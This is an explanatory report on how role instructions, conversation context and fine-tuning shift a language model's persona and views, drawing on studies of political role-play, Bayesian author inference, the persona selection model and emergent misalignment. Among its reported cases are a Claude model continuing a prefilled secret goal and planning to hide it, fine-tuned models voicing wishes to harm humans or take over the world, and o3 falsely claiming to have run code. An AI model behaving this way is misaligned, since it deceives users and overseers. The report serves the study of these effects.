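# How Role Instructions and Conversation Context Give One Language Model Different Personalities and Worldviews

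## How a language model uses the text it is given

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its context, which is all the text it receives before it makes a prediction. The weights stay the same from one request to the next, but a different context can make the same model appear to have a different personality and different opinions.

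Changing a single word in a role instruction can change a model's answers. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models yes-or-no political questions, such as "Should the state stop using taxes to subsidize art and entertainment?" The models included Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Before each question, the researchers instructed the model to play a political consultant or similar adviser with either a "left" or a "right" position. They then counted the questions for which yes was the more likely answer. Gemma's count differed markedly between the two roles, on both economic questions and questions of personal freedom, so for some questions the same weights favored yes in one role and no in the other.

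Most of the other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hardly shifted, but two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, shifted as Gemma did. When Bianchi and colleagues averaged the probability of a yes instead of counting the likelier answers, the shift looked much weaker, even in these three models. The way a model produces an answer explains how answers can flip while probabilities barely change.

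Other role instructions cause much larger shifts. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, play each of 200,000 invented people. In each role, the model responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which scores respondents on an economic axis and a social one. Adding the label "right-authoritarian" to the people's descriptions moved the average social score 7.18 points towards the authoritarian end, and adding "left-libertarian" moved it 1.90 points the other way. This put the two averages about nine points apart on a twenty-point axis, a gap that is hard to get unless many answers change from disagreement to agreement.

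### Tokens, probabilities and the choice of an answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 of them, and a rare word may take several. For any context, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary: how likely that token is to come next. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, writes this next-token distribution as

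p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1})

where x_i is the next token, x_1 to x_{i−1} are the tokens before it, and the bar means "given". A poem, a refusal and a profession of faith all come out of the same calculation, one token at a time.

Software around the network then picks a token. It can always take the most likely one (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). If yes has a probability of 51% and no has 49%, greedy decoding gives yes every time, while sampling gives no on nearly half the tries. This would explain the oddity in the Gemma result if the probabilities are nearly even on many questions. An instruction that lowers yes from 51% to 49% flips the most likely answer on all of those questions but lowers the average probability of yes by only two percentage points.

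Sampling usually has a setting called temperature. A value below 1 concentrates the draws on the likelier tokens, and a value above 1 spreads them out. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that assign a model two opposed roles at once, such as a conservative and a progressive, and drew three answers to every question at a temperature of 0.7. Anyone who compares two roles using sampled answers needs to repeat each question, because a single pair of opposite answers might be due to chance.

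Greedy decoding removes randomness from a model's output. Andreas used it with a GPT-3 model from OpenAI to continue a short story in which someone named Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted the two would fall at the same rate. When the story described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicted the ball would land first, and then added that Pat was wrong. Only the description of Pat had changed, so it must account for the difference. Researchers call this mechanism conditioning, which means changing the probabilities of what comes next by changing the text that comes before. The same mechanism operates in the political cases, although those concern opinion rather than physics.

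After each choice, the software adds the new token to the context and runs the network again. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". Many words could follow. If the next word sampled is "sentient", the probabilities for the rest of the sentence shift to suit an author who thinks rutabagas are sentient, even though the opening words did not imply such an author. Two samples from the same context can therefore diverge at a single token and go on to express quite different beliefs.

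Language models are far from perfectly coherent. In another of Andreas's GPT-3 samples, the narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother's death, then recalls that her mother always made it for her as a child, even though the earlier sentence was in the context.

The probability of an answer longer than one token is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Since products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. *ACE-Align* (2026), which compares how models answer questions about cultural values for different groups of people, scores each answer option with such a sum, then rescales the results so that the options' probabilities add up to one.

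### A chat as one document

A language model processes a conversation as a single document. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the format used at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as a transcript with marked turns. The user's words go into the turn marked as the human's, and the model completes the turn marked as the assistant's. When the user replies, the software adds the reply to the transcript and the model continues from there. The model carries over nothing from earlier turns except what the transcript contains. If the software cuts the opening of a long conversation to save space, the model can no longer use that text.

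Many chats begin with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the first user turn. The product's developer usually writes it, and the user often never sees it. It usually contains any role instruction, which is text that tells the model who to be. A role instruction can be as short as one sentence. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, used only "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and a matching sentence for a conservative Republican.

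A role instruction, a user's message and the model's own last reply have different authors, but the network receives them all as tokens in one sequence, and the markers that separate them are tokens too. Developers can train a model to give more weight to the system prompt than to a user's turn, but this priority is a learned tendency tied to marked positions in the text, and it varies. In the experiments of Bianchi and colleagues, political instructions in the system prompt had little effect on most models. The researchers got larger shifts, especially from newer and bigger models, by putting a few sample questions with partisan answers into the user's turn, without any instruction to take a side. Lee and colleagues avoided the question of which text takes priority by writing both of their opposed roles into a single system prompt, with equal standing and no rule for settling disputes.

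The model's own replies are also part of the text it continues, so a developer can write part of one. Marks and colleagues describe a test on Claude Opus 4 in which a user asks what sets it apart from other AI assistants. The testers had already written the start of the model's reasoning, where its own words would normally go: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", then reasoned about how to hide this from the user. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's training encouraged that goal. But paperclips are a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and a text that opens with an AI's secret goal is likely to be such a story.

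### Training that changes the weights

Context affects a language model only while the text is in its input, whereas training changes the model's weights, which stay changed until further training.

In the first phase, pre-training, the network is trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of books, articles, code and web pages. The result, called a base model, has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, but it can imitate a chatbot passably if the context sets one up. Marks and colleagues recall a method from 2021 in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The network was still continuing a document, and the samples made a helpful reply the likely continuation.

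Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers run the model on dialogues and adjust the weights so that the assistant's turns are closer to what they want, for example more accurate or less harmful. Post-training often has several stages. One common stage trains the model on written examples of good replies, and another trains it on pairs of a better and a worse reply.

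Fine-tuning is a wider term for any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, by the original developer or anyone else who has the weights. Post-training consists largely of fine-tuning, and a finished assistant can be fine-tuned further, for example on legal documents or one person's letters.

Developers can post-train one base model into several different models. Meta post-trained its Llama 3.1 8B base model to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the Allen Institute for AI used the same base model to make Tülu 3. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) included both in the seven pairs of base and post-trained models they studied in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They compared how the same descriptions of a person affect a model before and after post-training.

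### Personas, and how far they move an answer

In this report, a persona is a profile of traits, beliefs and style that a model's text expresses in a given context. Examples are the left-wing consultant and the Assistant, the default persona that post-training gives a chat model. This definition leaves open whether anything in the network holds those beliefs.

To say how far a persona moves an answer, one could compare percentages, but percentages behave badly near 0 and 100. Researchers often use log odds instead. For two possible answers A and B, the log odds are

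z = log p(A) − log p(B) = log [ p(A) / p(B) ]

with the natural logarithm. When A and B are equally likely, z is 0. It is positive when A is likelier and negative when B is, and swapping the two answers only changes its sign. If A and B are the only answers that count, z converts back to a probability by p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Zhou and colleagues base their measurements on this. Their prompt contains a line about a person ("You accept moderate risk"), a situation, and two options marked A and B, and ends with a request to answer with one letter. They run it twice with one attribute of the person changed, for instance to a higher or lower tolerance for risk. They then subtract one z from the other to get the effect of that attribute on that question.

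Adding 2 to the log odds multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The resulting change in probability depends on the starting probability.

| Probability of A before | Probability after a shift of +2 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 23 |
| 50% | 88% | 38 |
| 95% | 99.3% | 4.3 |

If an answer has starting probability p₀ and a persona shifts its log-odds by η, the new probability is p₀e^η / (1 − p₀ + p₀e^η). *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study of models that stand in for human users, derives from this rule how far an answer's probability can still move. An answer that starts at 95% can gain at most five percentage points, however strong the persona. A table of percentage-point changes would therefore make the persona look weak on this question and strong on an evenly split one, even though η was the same for both.

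A shift of 2 in log odds is realistic. In the post-trained models Zhou and colleagues studied, the typical effect of changing one attribute (the root mean square, which gives large effects more weight) was 1.72 in OLMo-3, 2.05 in Tülu 3 and 6.68 in Qwen2.5. A shift of 6.68 would move an answer from 5% to about 98%. The move from 49% to 51% that flipped a greedy answer was a shift of only 0.08, so a flipped answer alone is very little evidence of how strongly a role instruction affected the model.

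Log odds also have weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues calculate theirs from the first token alone, and they warn that this token may not match what a model would write when answering freely. Capitalization is another problem because "good" and "Good" are different tokens, so Kozlowski and colleagues counted both forms when they measured the log odds between two words. Some companies also do not release the probabilities. For GPT-5 mini and nano, Bianchi and colleagues had to run each question ten times and use the share of yes answers. This estimate is coarse because if all ten answers are yes, the log odds could be 3, 10 or higher.

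We can now ask two questions. The first is how context selects a persona, so that a single sentence about a Democrat, a few sample answers, or the model's own earlier words can change the probabilities of answers to questions the context never mentions. The second arises because the authors of the training text contradict each other on politics, religion, morals and many plain facts. Does a model trained to predict all of them contradict itself too, or does it keep their views apart and express each one only in contexts that fit it?

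## How a model infers who is speaking

A sentence about one topic can change a model's answers on many others, because it is also evidence about who wrote the text. Suppose an opinion column opens by praising a tax cut. People who praise tax cuts also tend to hold certain views on gun laws and schools, so a reader can better predict the rest of the column by inferring what sort of person wrote it. A language model is trained to predict text, so inferring the author improves its predictions too.

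If every document comes from one of several kinds of author, the exact prediction is a sum over those authors:

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | author, context) × p(author | context)

The first factor is the probability that a particular author would continue the text this way. The second is the probability that this author wrote the text so far. Authors who fit the context well contribute nearly all of the sum.

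Each new sentence changes the second factor by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives:

p(author | context, sentence) = p(sentence | author, context) × p(author | context) / p(sentence | context)

The denominator is the probability of the sentence averaged over all the authors. An author who was more likely than average to write the sentence gains probability, and one who was less likely loses some. Before there is any text, each author's probability, called the prior, is their share of the training documents.

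An "author" here can be a person, a type of person, a newspaper or a genre. A source cue is anything in the context that shows which kind of author is speaking, such as a byline, a spelling habit or an opinion about taxes.

These formulas describe an ideal predictor, whose probabilities exactly match the process that produced the documents. A real network only approximates it. Training doesn't require the network to store a list of authors or compute the sum, since any calculation with the same output gets the same score.

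### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas devised a simple case in which a committee writes an encyclopedia and each article has a single author. A third of the members are A-type authors, who believe a set of propositions A, such as "cats are mammals". Another third are B-type, who believe a different set, B. The rest are O-type, who believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other.

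The sums are easy to do by hand if each set has ten propositions, the sets do not overlap, and authors pick at random from what they believe, with repeats allowed. Suppose an article opens with a proposition from A. An A-type author had a 1 in 10 chance of writing it. An O-type author, with twenty propositions to choose from, had a 1 in 20 chance, and a B-type author had none. The priors are equal, so after rescaling, the A-type author has probability 2/3 and the O-type author 1/3. An A-type author always continues with something from A and an O-type author does so half the time, which gives

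p(next from A) = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6

Every further proposition from A doubles the odds of an A-type author against an O-type one.

| A-propositions so far | A-type author | O-type author | Next proposition is from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 83.3% |
| 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 90% |
| 5 | 32/33 | 1/33 | 98.5% |
| 10 | 1024/1025 | 1/1025 | 99.95% |

At the start, each of the twenty propositions has a 5% chance of coming next. After the one about cats, the chance rises to 8.3% for each proposition in A and falls to 1.7% for each one in B, including those unrelated to cats. A remark about taxes can shift a model's answers about gun laws in the same way.

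Each A-proposition adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the log odds of an A-type author over an O-type one. The probability of an A-type author therefore rises a lot at first and then barely at all. If a B-proposition follows five A-propositions, that probability drops from 97% to zero, because A-type authors never write B-propositions, and the next proposition is again as likely to come from B as from A. Real authors are less rigid, so a single odd sentence seldom rules anyone out.

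Training penalizes a language model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. After five A-propositions, a predictor that ignored authorship and gave the two sets even chances would incur an average penalty of 0.69 for the choice between them, while the ideal predictor would incur 0.08. This difference pushes a network towards tracking who is writing.

Andreas generated 10,000 documents of ten propositions each, split equally among A-type, B-type and O-type authors, and trained a network on them. Nothing in the documents identified the author's type. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, called the hidden state, as a list of numbers (here 512). Of the documents the trained network then wrote, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36%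 only with an O-type author.

He then used a linear classifier, which only computes a weighted sum, to identify the author's type from the network's internal numbers at the fifth token. It was 98% accurate on new documents. If the two sets do not overlap and each proposition is one token, this is close to the best possible score. An O-type author picks the first five propositions from the same set one time in sixteen, and then looks like an A-type or B-type author. Since a third of the documents have O-type authors, even an ideal predictor would misclassify 1 document in 48, or about 2%.

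A classifier can find information that a network never uses, so Andreas also intervened on the hidden state. He averaged it over A-type articles and started the network from that average. The network then produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text the rest of the time. The information about the author in the hidden state therefore affected the network's output, although less reliably than in the ideal case.

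This network has no consistent view of its toy world. Two documents it generates may contradict each other, though most individual documents fit a single author. Andreas argues that it makes no sense to ask what such a model as a whole believes, because the beliefs belong to the authors it imitates. Whether this also applies to the contradictions in real training text is an open question.

### Reviews and truthful answers

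Real product reviews resemble the encyclopedia in that reviewers disagree about whether a product is any good, but a single review usually sticks to one verdict. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained an LSTM on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units, the "sentiment neuron", tracked the reviewer's verdict and distinguished positive ratings from negative ones with 92% accuracy. By holding this unit at its highest or lowest value, the researchers controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints. Some of the generated reviews were full of grammatical mistakes, so the network had learned to track the reviewer's attitude before it could write properly.

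In models trained on general web text, the evidence comes from prompts. TruthfulQA, a test by Lin, Hilton and Evans, consists of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. According to Andreas, the model answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary question-and-answer prompt. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought carefully about them, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions, so the difference must come from who seemed to be answering. With the ordinary prompt, larger models also did worse than small ones, as expected if better predictors are better at reproducing common mistakes.

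Even Professor Smith was wrong on 42% of the questions. Andreas treats errors like this, and stories that contradict themselves halfway through, as failures either to infer the author's state or to act on it. One cause he suggests is that training documents have no labels for what their authors believed or wanted, and a network that has to discover such hidden variables without labels often learns the wrong ones. In earlier research on grammar, a few dozen annotated examples helped a great deal, so he proposes annotating some documents with facts about their authors. A second cause is that a person's full set of beliefs and goals would not fit into the few thousand tokens of context that models had in 2022. A third is that a network with a fixed amount of computation per token cannot do the open-ended search that planning may need.

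His framework also simplifies how people write. In its fuller version, people form intentions from their beliefs and desires, then write text based on those intentions. Some web text, such as the output of automated systems, has no such person behind it. All the experiments he reviews were in English, and he expects weaker results in languages with less training text.

### Simulators and role play

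In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, a writer using the name Janus published an essay called "Simulators". Earlier writers on AI safety had sorted future systems into types such as oracles, which answer questions. As Scott Alexander explains in *janus simulators*, Janus argued that GPT models belong to none of these types. The essay compares the trained network to the laws of physics, and the characters in the network's text to objects that move according to those laws. Janus calls the network a simulator and the characters simulacra. On this view, a character may have goals even though the network that generates its lines has none.

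Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed the idea for chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They consider a chatbot closer to an improviser than to an actor who studies one character beforehand and then plays it. At any point in a conversation, many characters are consistent with the text so far. They say the chatbot maintains a "superposition" of these characters, meaning a probability distribution over them, which the conversation gradually refines.

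They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. They argue that the chatbot doesn't settle on an object at the start, as a person would, and only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits those answers. If the user then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start.

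The superposition corresponds to p(author | context) in the formula, with objects in place of authors. Each answer is evidence that rules out some candidates. If only a fox and a wolf remain and are equally likely, half of the regenerated replies will name the fox. Regeneration is needed because a single finished game would look the same whether or not the object was fixed at the start. An ideal predictor that chooses token by token produces the same complete texts, in the same proportions, as one that picks an author first and keeps it throughout. In the encyclopedia, both methods yield one third of each type.

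As an exception, Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could write the object down in hidden notes before the first question. The notes would then be part of its context, and every later answer would have to fit them.

Apart from the formula, much of this vocabulary is metaphor. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether characters are explicitly represented in the system. The network only has to output probabilities for the next token, though "simulator" can suggest that it runs an inner model of a person step by step. One B-proposition is enough to eliminate the A-type author, so the set of candidates doesn't always narrow gradually toward the likeliest one. Shanahan and colleagues also mainly discuss base models, so they leave open how far post-training fixes a character in advance.

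### In-context learning as inference

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its context without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains this ability with the same sum, but over "concepts" instead of authors. A concept is a hidden property of a whole document that affects what comes next at each point in the text. Wikipedia biographies, for instance, tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the text "Marie Curie was" most likely continues with "Polish", because the examples suggest a document of that kind.

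Prompts like this differ from ordinary documents because a biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each example brings some misleading evidence along with the useful kind. Xie and colleagues prove that the most likely answer still converges to the correct one as examples accumulate, if the useful evidence in each example outweighs the error from the unnatural jumps. After n examples, a wrong concept's weight relative to the right one is exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r stays negative, this weight shrinks towards zero. In the encyclopedia, r is −log 2 for an O-type author during a run of A-propositions, so the odds against that author double with each proposition. When two concepts are too similar for the proof to apply, the error still falls as the examples get longer.

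The proof depends on three strong assumptions. The first is that documents come from hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each one. The others are that the language model fits the training distribution exactly and that the concept behind the prompt is among those in training.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on about ten million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text came from only one concept, which left nothing to infer, and when the text had random transitions between tokens. Variety was therefore not enough, and the network also needed documents with a consistent hidden property. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training text.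 If personas worked exactly this way, a model could play only the kinds of characters it had already seen. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might overcome this limit by recombining parts it has learned separately, such as the meaning of one concept and the syntax of another.

Some of their results fit the theory poorly. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, although four independent examples should provide about the same evidence in any order. In some settings, prompts with no examples worked better than prompts with a few. Networks with 12 and 16 layers predicted ordinary text equally well, yet the 16-layer network scored 85% on the prompts and the 12-layer network scored 81%. A network's average score on next-token prediction therefore doesn't fully determine how well it infers the hidden property.

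*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical paper on causal learning, cautions that Xie and colleagues did not prove that arbitrary natural-language prompts trigger Bayesian inference. It accepts that trained networks can come close to the right answers in controlled tasks, citing experiments by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra that compare small networks with exact calculations. Neither Xie and colleagues' work nor these experiments imply that training itself works by Bayes' rule.

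### Whether real models follow Bayes' rule

The closest test on personas is by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether it would say various statements, after showing it up to 128 similar questions with answers that fit a persona. The five personas, which included a narcissist and a moral nihilist, were ones the model rarely expresses by default. Bigelow and colleagues then fitted Bayes' rule in its log-odds form, with P for the persona and N for its absence:

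log [p(P | context) / p(N | context)] = log [p(P) / p(N)] + log [p(context | P) / p(context | N)]

The first term on the right is the prior and the second is the evidence from the examples. Because the personas start with low priors, the formula implies that the answers will change little over the first few examples, change quickly around the 50% mark, and then level off. The model's answers followed this curve. On data left out of the fit, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across the five personas.

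This is strong evidence about the shape of the updates but weaker evidence that the network applies Bayes' rule internally, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted the prior and the strength of the evidence to the model's behavior. To get the close fit, they also had to let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. Later examples therefore counted for less in Llama, whereas in the encyclopedia the tenth A-proposition counts for as much as the first. An ideal predictor would also discount later examples if they partly repeated earlier ones, so the discount isn't necessarily an error.

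Another test checks whether a model has the martingale property of an ideal predictor, which never expects its own prediction to rise or fall on average. After one A-proposition, the chance that the next is from A is 5/6. If it is, the chance for the one after that rises to 9/10, and if it isn't, the chance falls to 1/2. The weighted average of these two chances is 5/6 × 9/10 + 1/6 × 1/2 = 5/6, the same as the original prediction. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply priors for statistical models, recounts evidence that language models violate this property on data whose order carries no information. The researchers who found the violations concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

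Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, list related findings. Language models weight evidence by its position in the context, and *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) concludes that they follow Bayes' rule only on average over the possible orders of the evidence. These results rule out exact Bayesian updating on shuffled examples. They matter less for ordinary prose, where order carries information. The latest paragraph of a document is often the best guide to the next one, so a network trained on such documents can predict better by weighting positions differently.

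More capable models also seem to be better at this inference. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures how coherently models revise the probabilities they assign to propositions when evidence appears in the context. The revisions of larger and more capable pre-trained models were more consistent with Bayes' theorem.

Filbry and colleagues tested models' explicit estimates instead of their next-token predictions. In one task, a model was the guesser in twenty questions, and the researchers compared its probabilities for the remaining animals with those calculated by Bayes' rule from its own judgments about single questions. In another, the model had to identify one of eight invented protein classes from experimental results, with every relevant probability given in the prompt. By the end of both tasks, models that answered directly gave the right answer at least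 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian did.

Most of this gap closed when models could write out intermediate steps before answering. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal on the simpler protein task. On a harder version that needed numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the simulation results, but it matched the ideal once it could run code.

The poor scores without reasoning don't rule out the author-inference account, even though a network also has no written steps to rely on when it infers an author while predicting a token. Pre-training gives a network constant practice at recognizing what kind of text it is in, but very little at multiplying out probabilities for invented proteins, so it could infer authors well despite doing poorly on the protein problems.

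Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities for future events were consistent with each other. If a model gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to its opposite, for example, betting on both at those odds is certain to lose money. When the researchers asked related questions in separate chats, almost every model broke each rule they tested in more than half of the cases. When they asked the questions within a single chat, the violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one case in 30 for Gemma. They think this is because nothing persists from one chat to the next. Andreas's LSTM also produced far more contradictions between its documents than within them.

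## How training gives a model its default character

A chat with no role instruction gives a language model little evidence about who should answer. A base model then falls back on its prior, the mix of authors in its training documents, so one sample might read like a patient tutor and the next like a rude forum user. Post-training changes this default by making the marker that opens the assistant's turn a strong cue that one character, the Assistant, is speaking.

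In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe a complete training recipe that they used on fairly small models. They first trained on about two million sample conversations, going through the set twice and adjusting the weights to make each written reply more probable. They then applied direct preference optimization to 270,000 pairs of replies, each pairing a better and a worse reply to the same request. This method raises the log odds of the better reply over the worse one. The requests in such data vary widely, but the assistant's turn always has the same markers and much the same manner, so training links the markers to that manner in the weights.

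None of these examples has to describe the character. When human raters compare pairs of replies, their combined choices shape the character. Raters may prefer the more agreeable reply each time and end up producing a flatterer, which none of them would have chosen. Anthropic also describes the character it wants in a long document called Claude's constitution. Marks and colleagues describe this document as partly an attempt to create a new archetype of an AI assistant, because existing fictional ones, such as HAL 9000, are poor role models.

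The default character depends on the chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 "Please write me a poem about cats" without any turn markers, it continued with closing quotation marks and programming-notebook metadata instead of a poem, as if the request were a line in a file. Even inside the normal format, a user message containing only "{prompt}", a placeholder common in code, led Claude Opus 4.5 to continue a Python script. The Assistant is therefore a very likely character in one kind of context, but the model can still produce other kinds of text elsewhere.

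### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues call their account of this process the persona selection model and credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas, Janus and Shanahan. In their account, pre-training teaches a model a distribution over personas, and post-training updates this distribution, using the training examples as evidence. The result is still a distribution, now over versions of the Assistant, and the context of each chat narrows it further. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the product behaves, so we can predict its behavior by asking what the Assistant would do.

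Marks and colleagues predict that training a model on an example with input x and output y makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt secret. The replies "I don't know of any system prompt" and "I can't share that" both keep the secret, but the first is a lie. On this account, training on the first reply makes the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

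The claim has limits, which its authors acknowledge. Post-training can teach skills that no character in the pre-training text had, such as the syntax for calling a software tool. The model can also stop playing the character, as with "{prompt}", or play it badly. The authors leave open whether the Assistant's traits explain everything the model does.

Some of the evidence comes from models making statements that no developer would want. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. These statements make sense if the model fills in the Assistant's missing details from human characters. They show where the details come from, but almost any theory of a network trained on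 human writing is compatible with them, so how fine-tuning generalizes is a better test.

### Fine-tuning as conditioning

The strictest version of the account says that fine-tuning a model is roughly equivalent to conditioning it. Each training example then works like a sentence added to the context, except that its effect stays in the weights:

p(persona | x, y) ∝ p(y | persona, x) × p(persona)

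The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to one. For example, suppose a model gives some probability to each of three versions of the Assistant, and the developer trains it on answers that contain a security hole nobody asked for.

| Version of the Assistant | Before | Chance of writing the hole | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 0.5% | 24% | 1% |
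| Careless | 9% | 10% | 49% | 26% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 27% | 73% |

The careless version gains most from the first example because it started out more likely, but the malicious version overtakes it after the second. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about it, all three versions would be about equally likely to write it. The example would then give no evidence about character, so the shares would stay at 90%, 9% and 1%.

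On this view, a plain statement about the Assistant should also be evidence. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." The training data contained no examples of Pangolin speaking German. When the researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

### Insecure code and archaic bird names

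In the best-known test, which resembles the invented example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on coding tasks with answers that contained security vulnerabilities (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models also began to give toxic responses to general prompts, especially GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Some expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. The educational control fits the conditioning account well, since writing insecure code for a good reason is no sign of malice.

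In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) put questions from Betley and colleagues' work to models fine-tuned in ways known to cause emergent misalignment. Only 8.9% to 17.4% of the answers were misaligned. Simple conditioning would suggest a much higher rate, because two examples already give the malicious version a 73% share in the table, and fine-tuning sets often contain thousands. The examples may largely repeat each other, so that each adds little new evidence, or training may favor a character who sabotages code but is civil in most conversations. The overall rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

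Critics object that the persona selection model explains such results too easily. They say that most people who write insecure code are poorly trained and mean well, so supporters could also have called it a success for the theory if the fine-tuned models had stayed friendly. Defenders reply that the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes. The assistant fills in a few missing lines of a program, and those lines always contain a vulnerability. One defender estimates that in about a sixth of the examples, the assistant opens a file to every user of the computer without being asked. Defenders also argue that the fine-tuned model should be compared with the model before fine-tuning, since malice can become more likely even if it stays rare. The table supports them on this point, but the critics are right that a prediction would be more convincing than an explanation afterwards.

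This objection applies less well to another result. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. The bird names in the training examples naturally suggest a speaker from that period. Even a critic who thought the insecure-code result could be explained either way conceded that this one was harder to dismiss, although some modern people may use old bird names for fun.

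The same researchers trained a model to respond like the benevolent Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it behaved like that film's murderous Terminator. The fine-tuning had apparently made the whole Terminator character available, and the date in the context led the model to play a version that the training had never rewarded.

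*Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the insecure-code effect as narrow fine-tuning eroding a model's safety alignment. Erosion could explain why almost any careless fine-tuning makes a model less safe, but not why a model stays aligned when its training prompts request insecure code for educational purposes, or why training on outdated bird names makes a model act as if it were in the 19th century.

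### Changing what an example teaches

If a training example is evidence about character, developers should be able to change what a model learns from it by changing the prompt and keeping the reply the same. Two groups tested this in October 2025, and both called the method inoculation prompting. It adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts and removes that request when the model is in use.

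In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short math problems with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model carried both habits over to unrelated questions. When the researchers added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. When the training examples had no system prompt, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the Spanish examples included the prompt, the model reliably answered in French.

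They then repeated the insecure-code experiment with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" as the system prompt during training. When tested without that prompt, the model gave far fewer misaligned answers than one trained on the unmodified data, but it still wrote insecure code. A training prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also reduced misaligned answers. A similarly worded prompt that never mentioned errors did not, so the protection depends on what the prompt describes.

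The character explanation fits one of their datasets poorly. The dataset contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, which are poor evidence of malice. Yet training on it also made models misaligned, while training on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent even in this data, and the inoculation prompt about malice did reduce the effect. But if any surprising side effect can count as a sign that the model inferred a bad character from the data, the explanation loses much of its predictive power.

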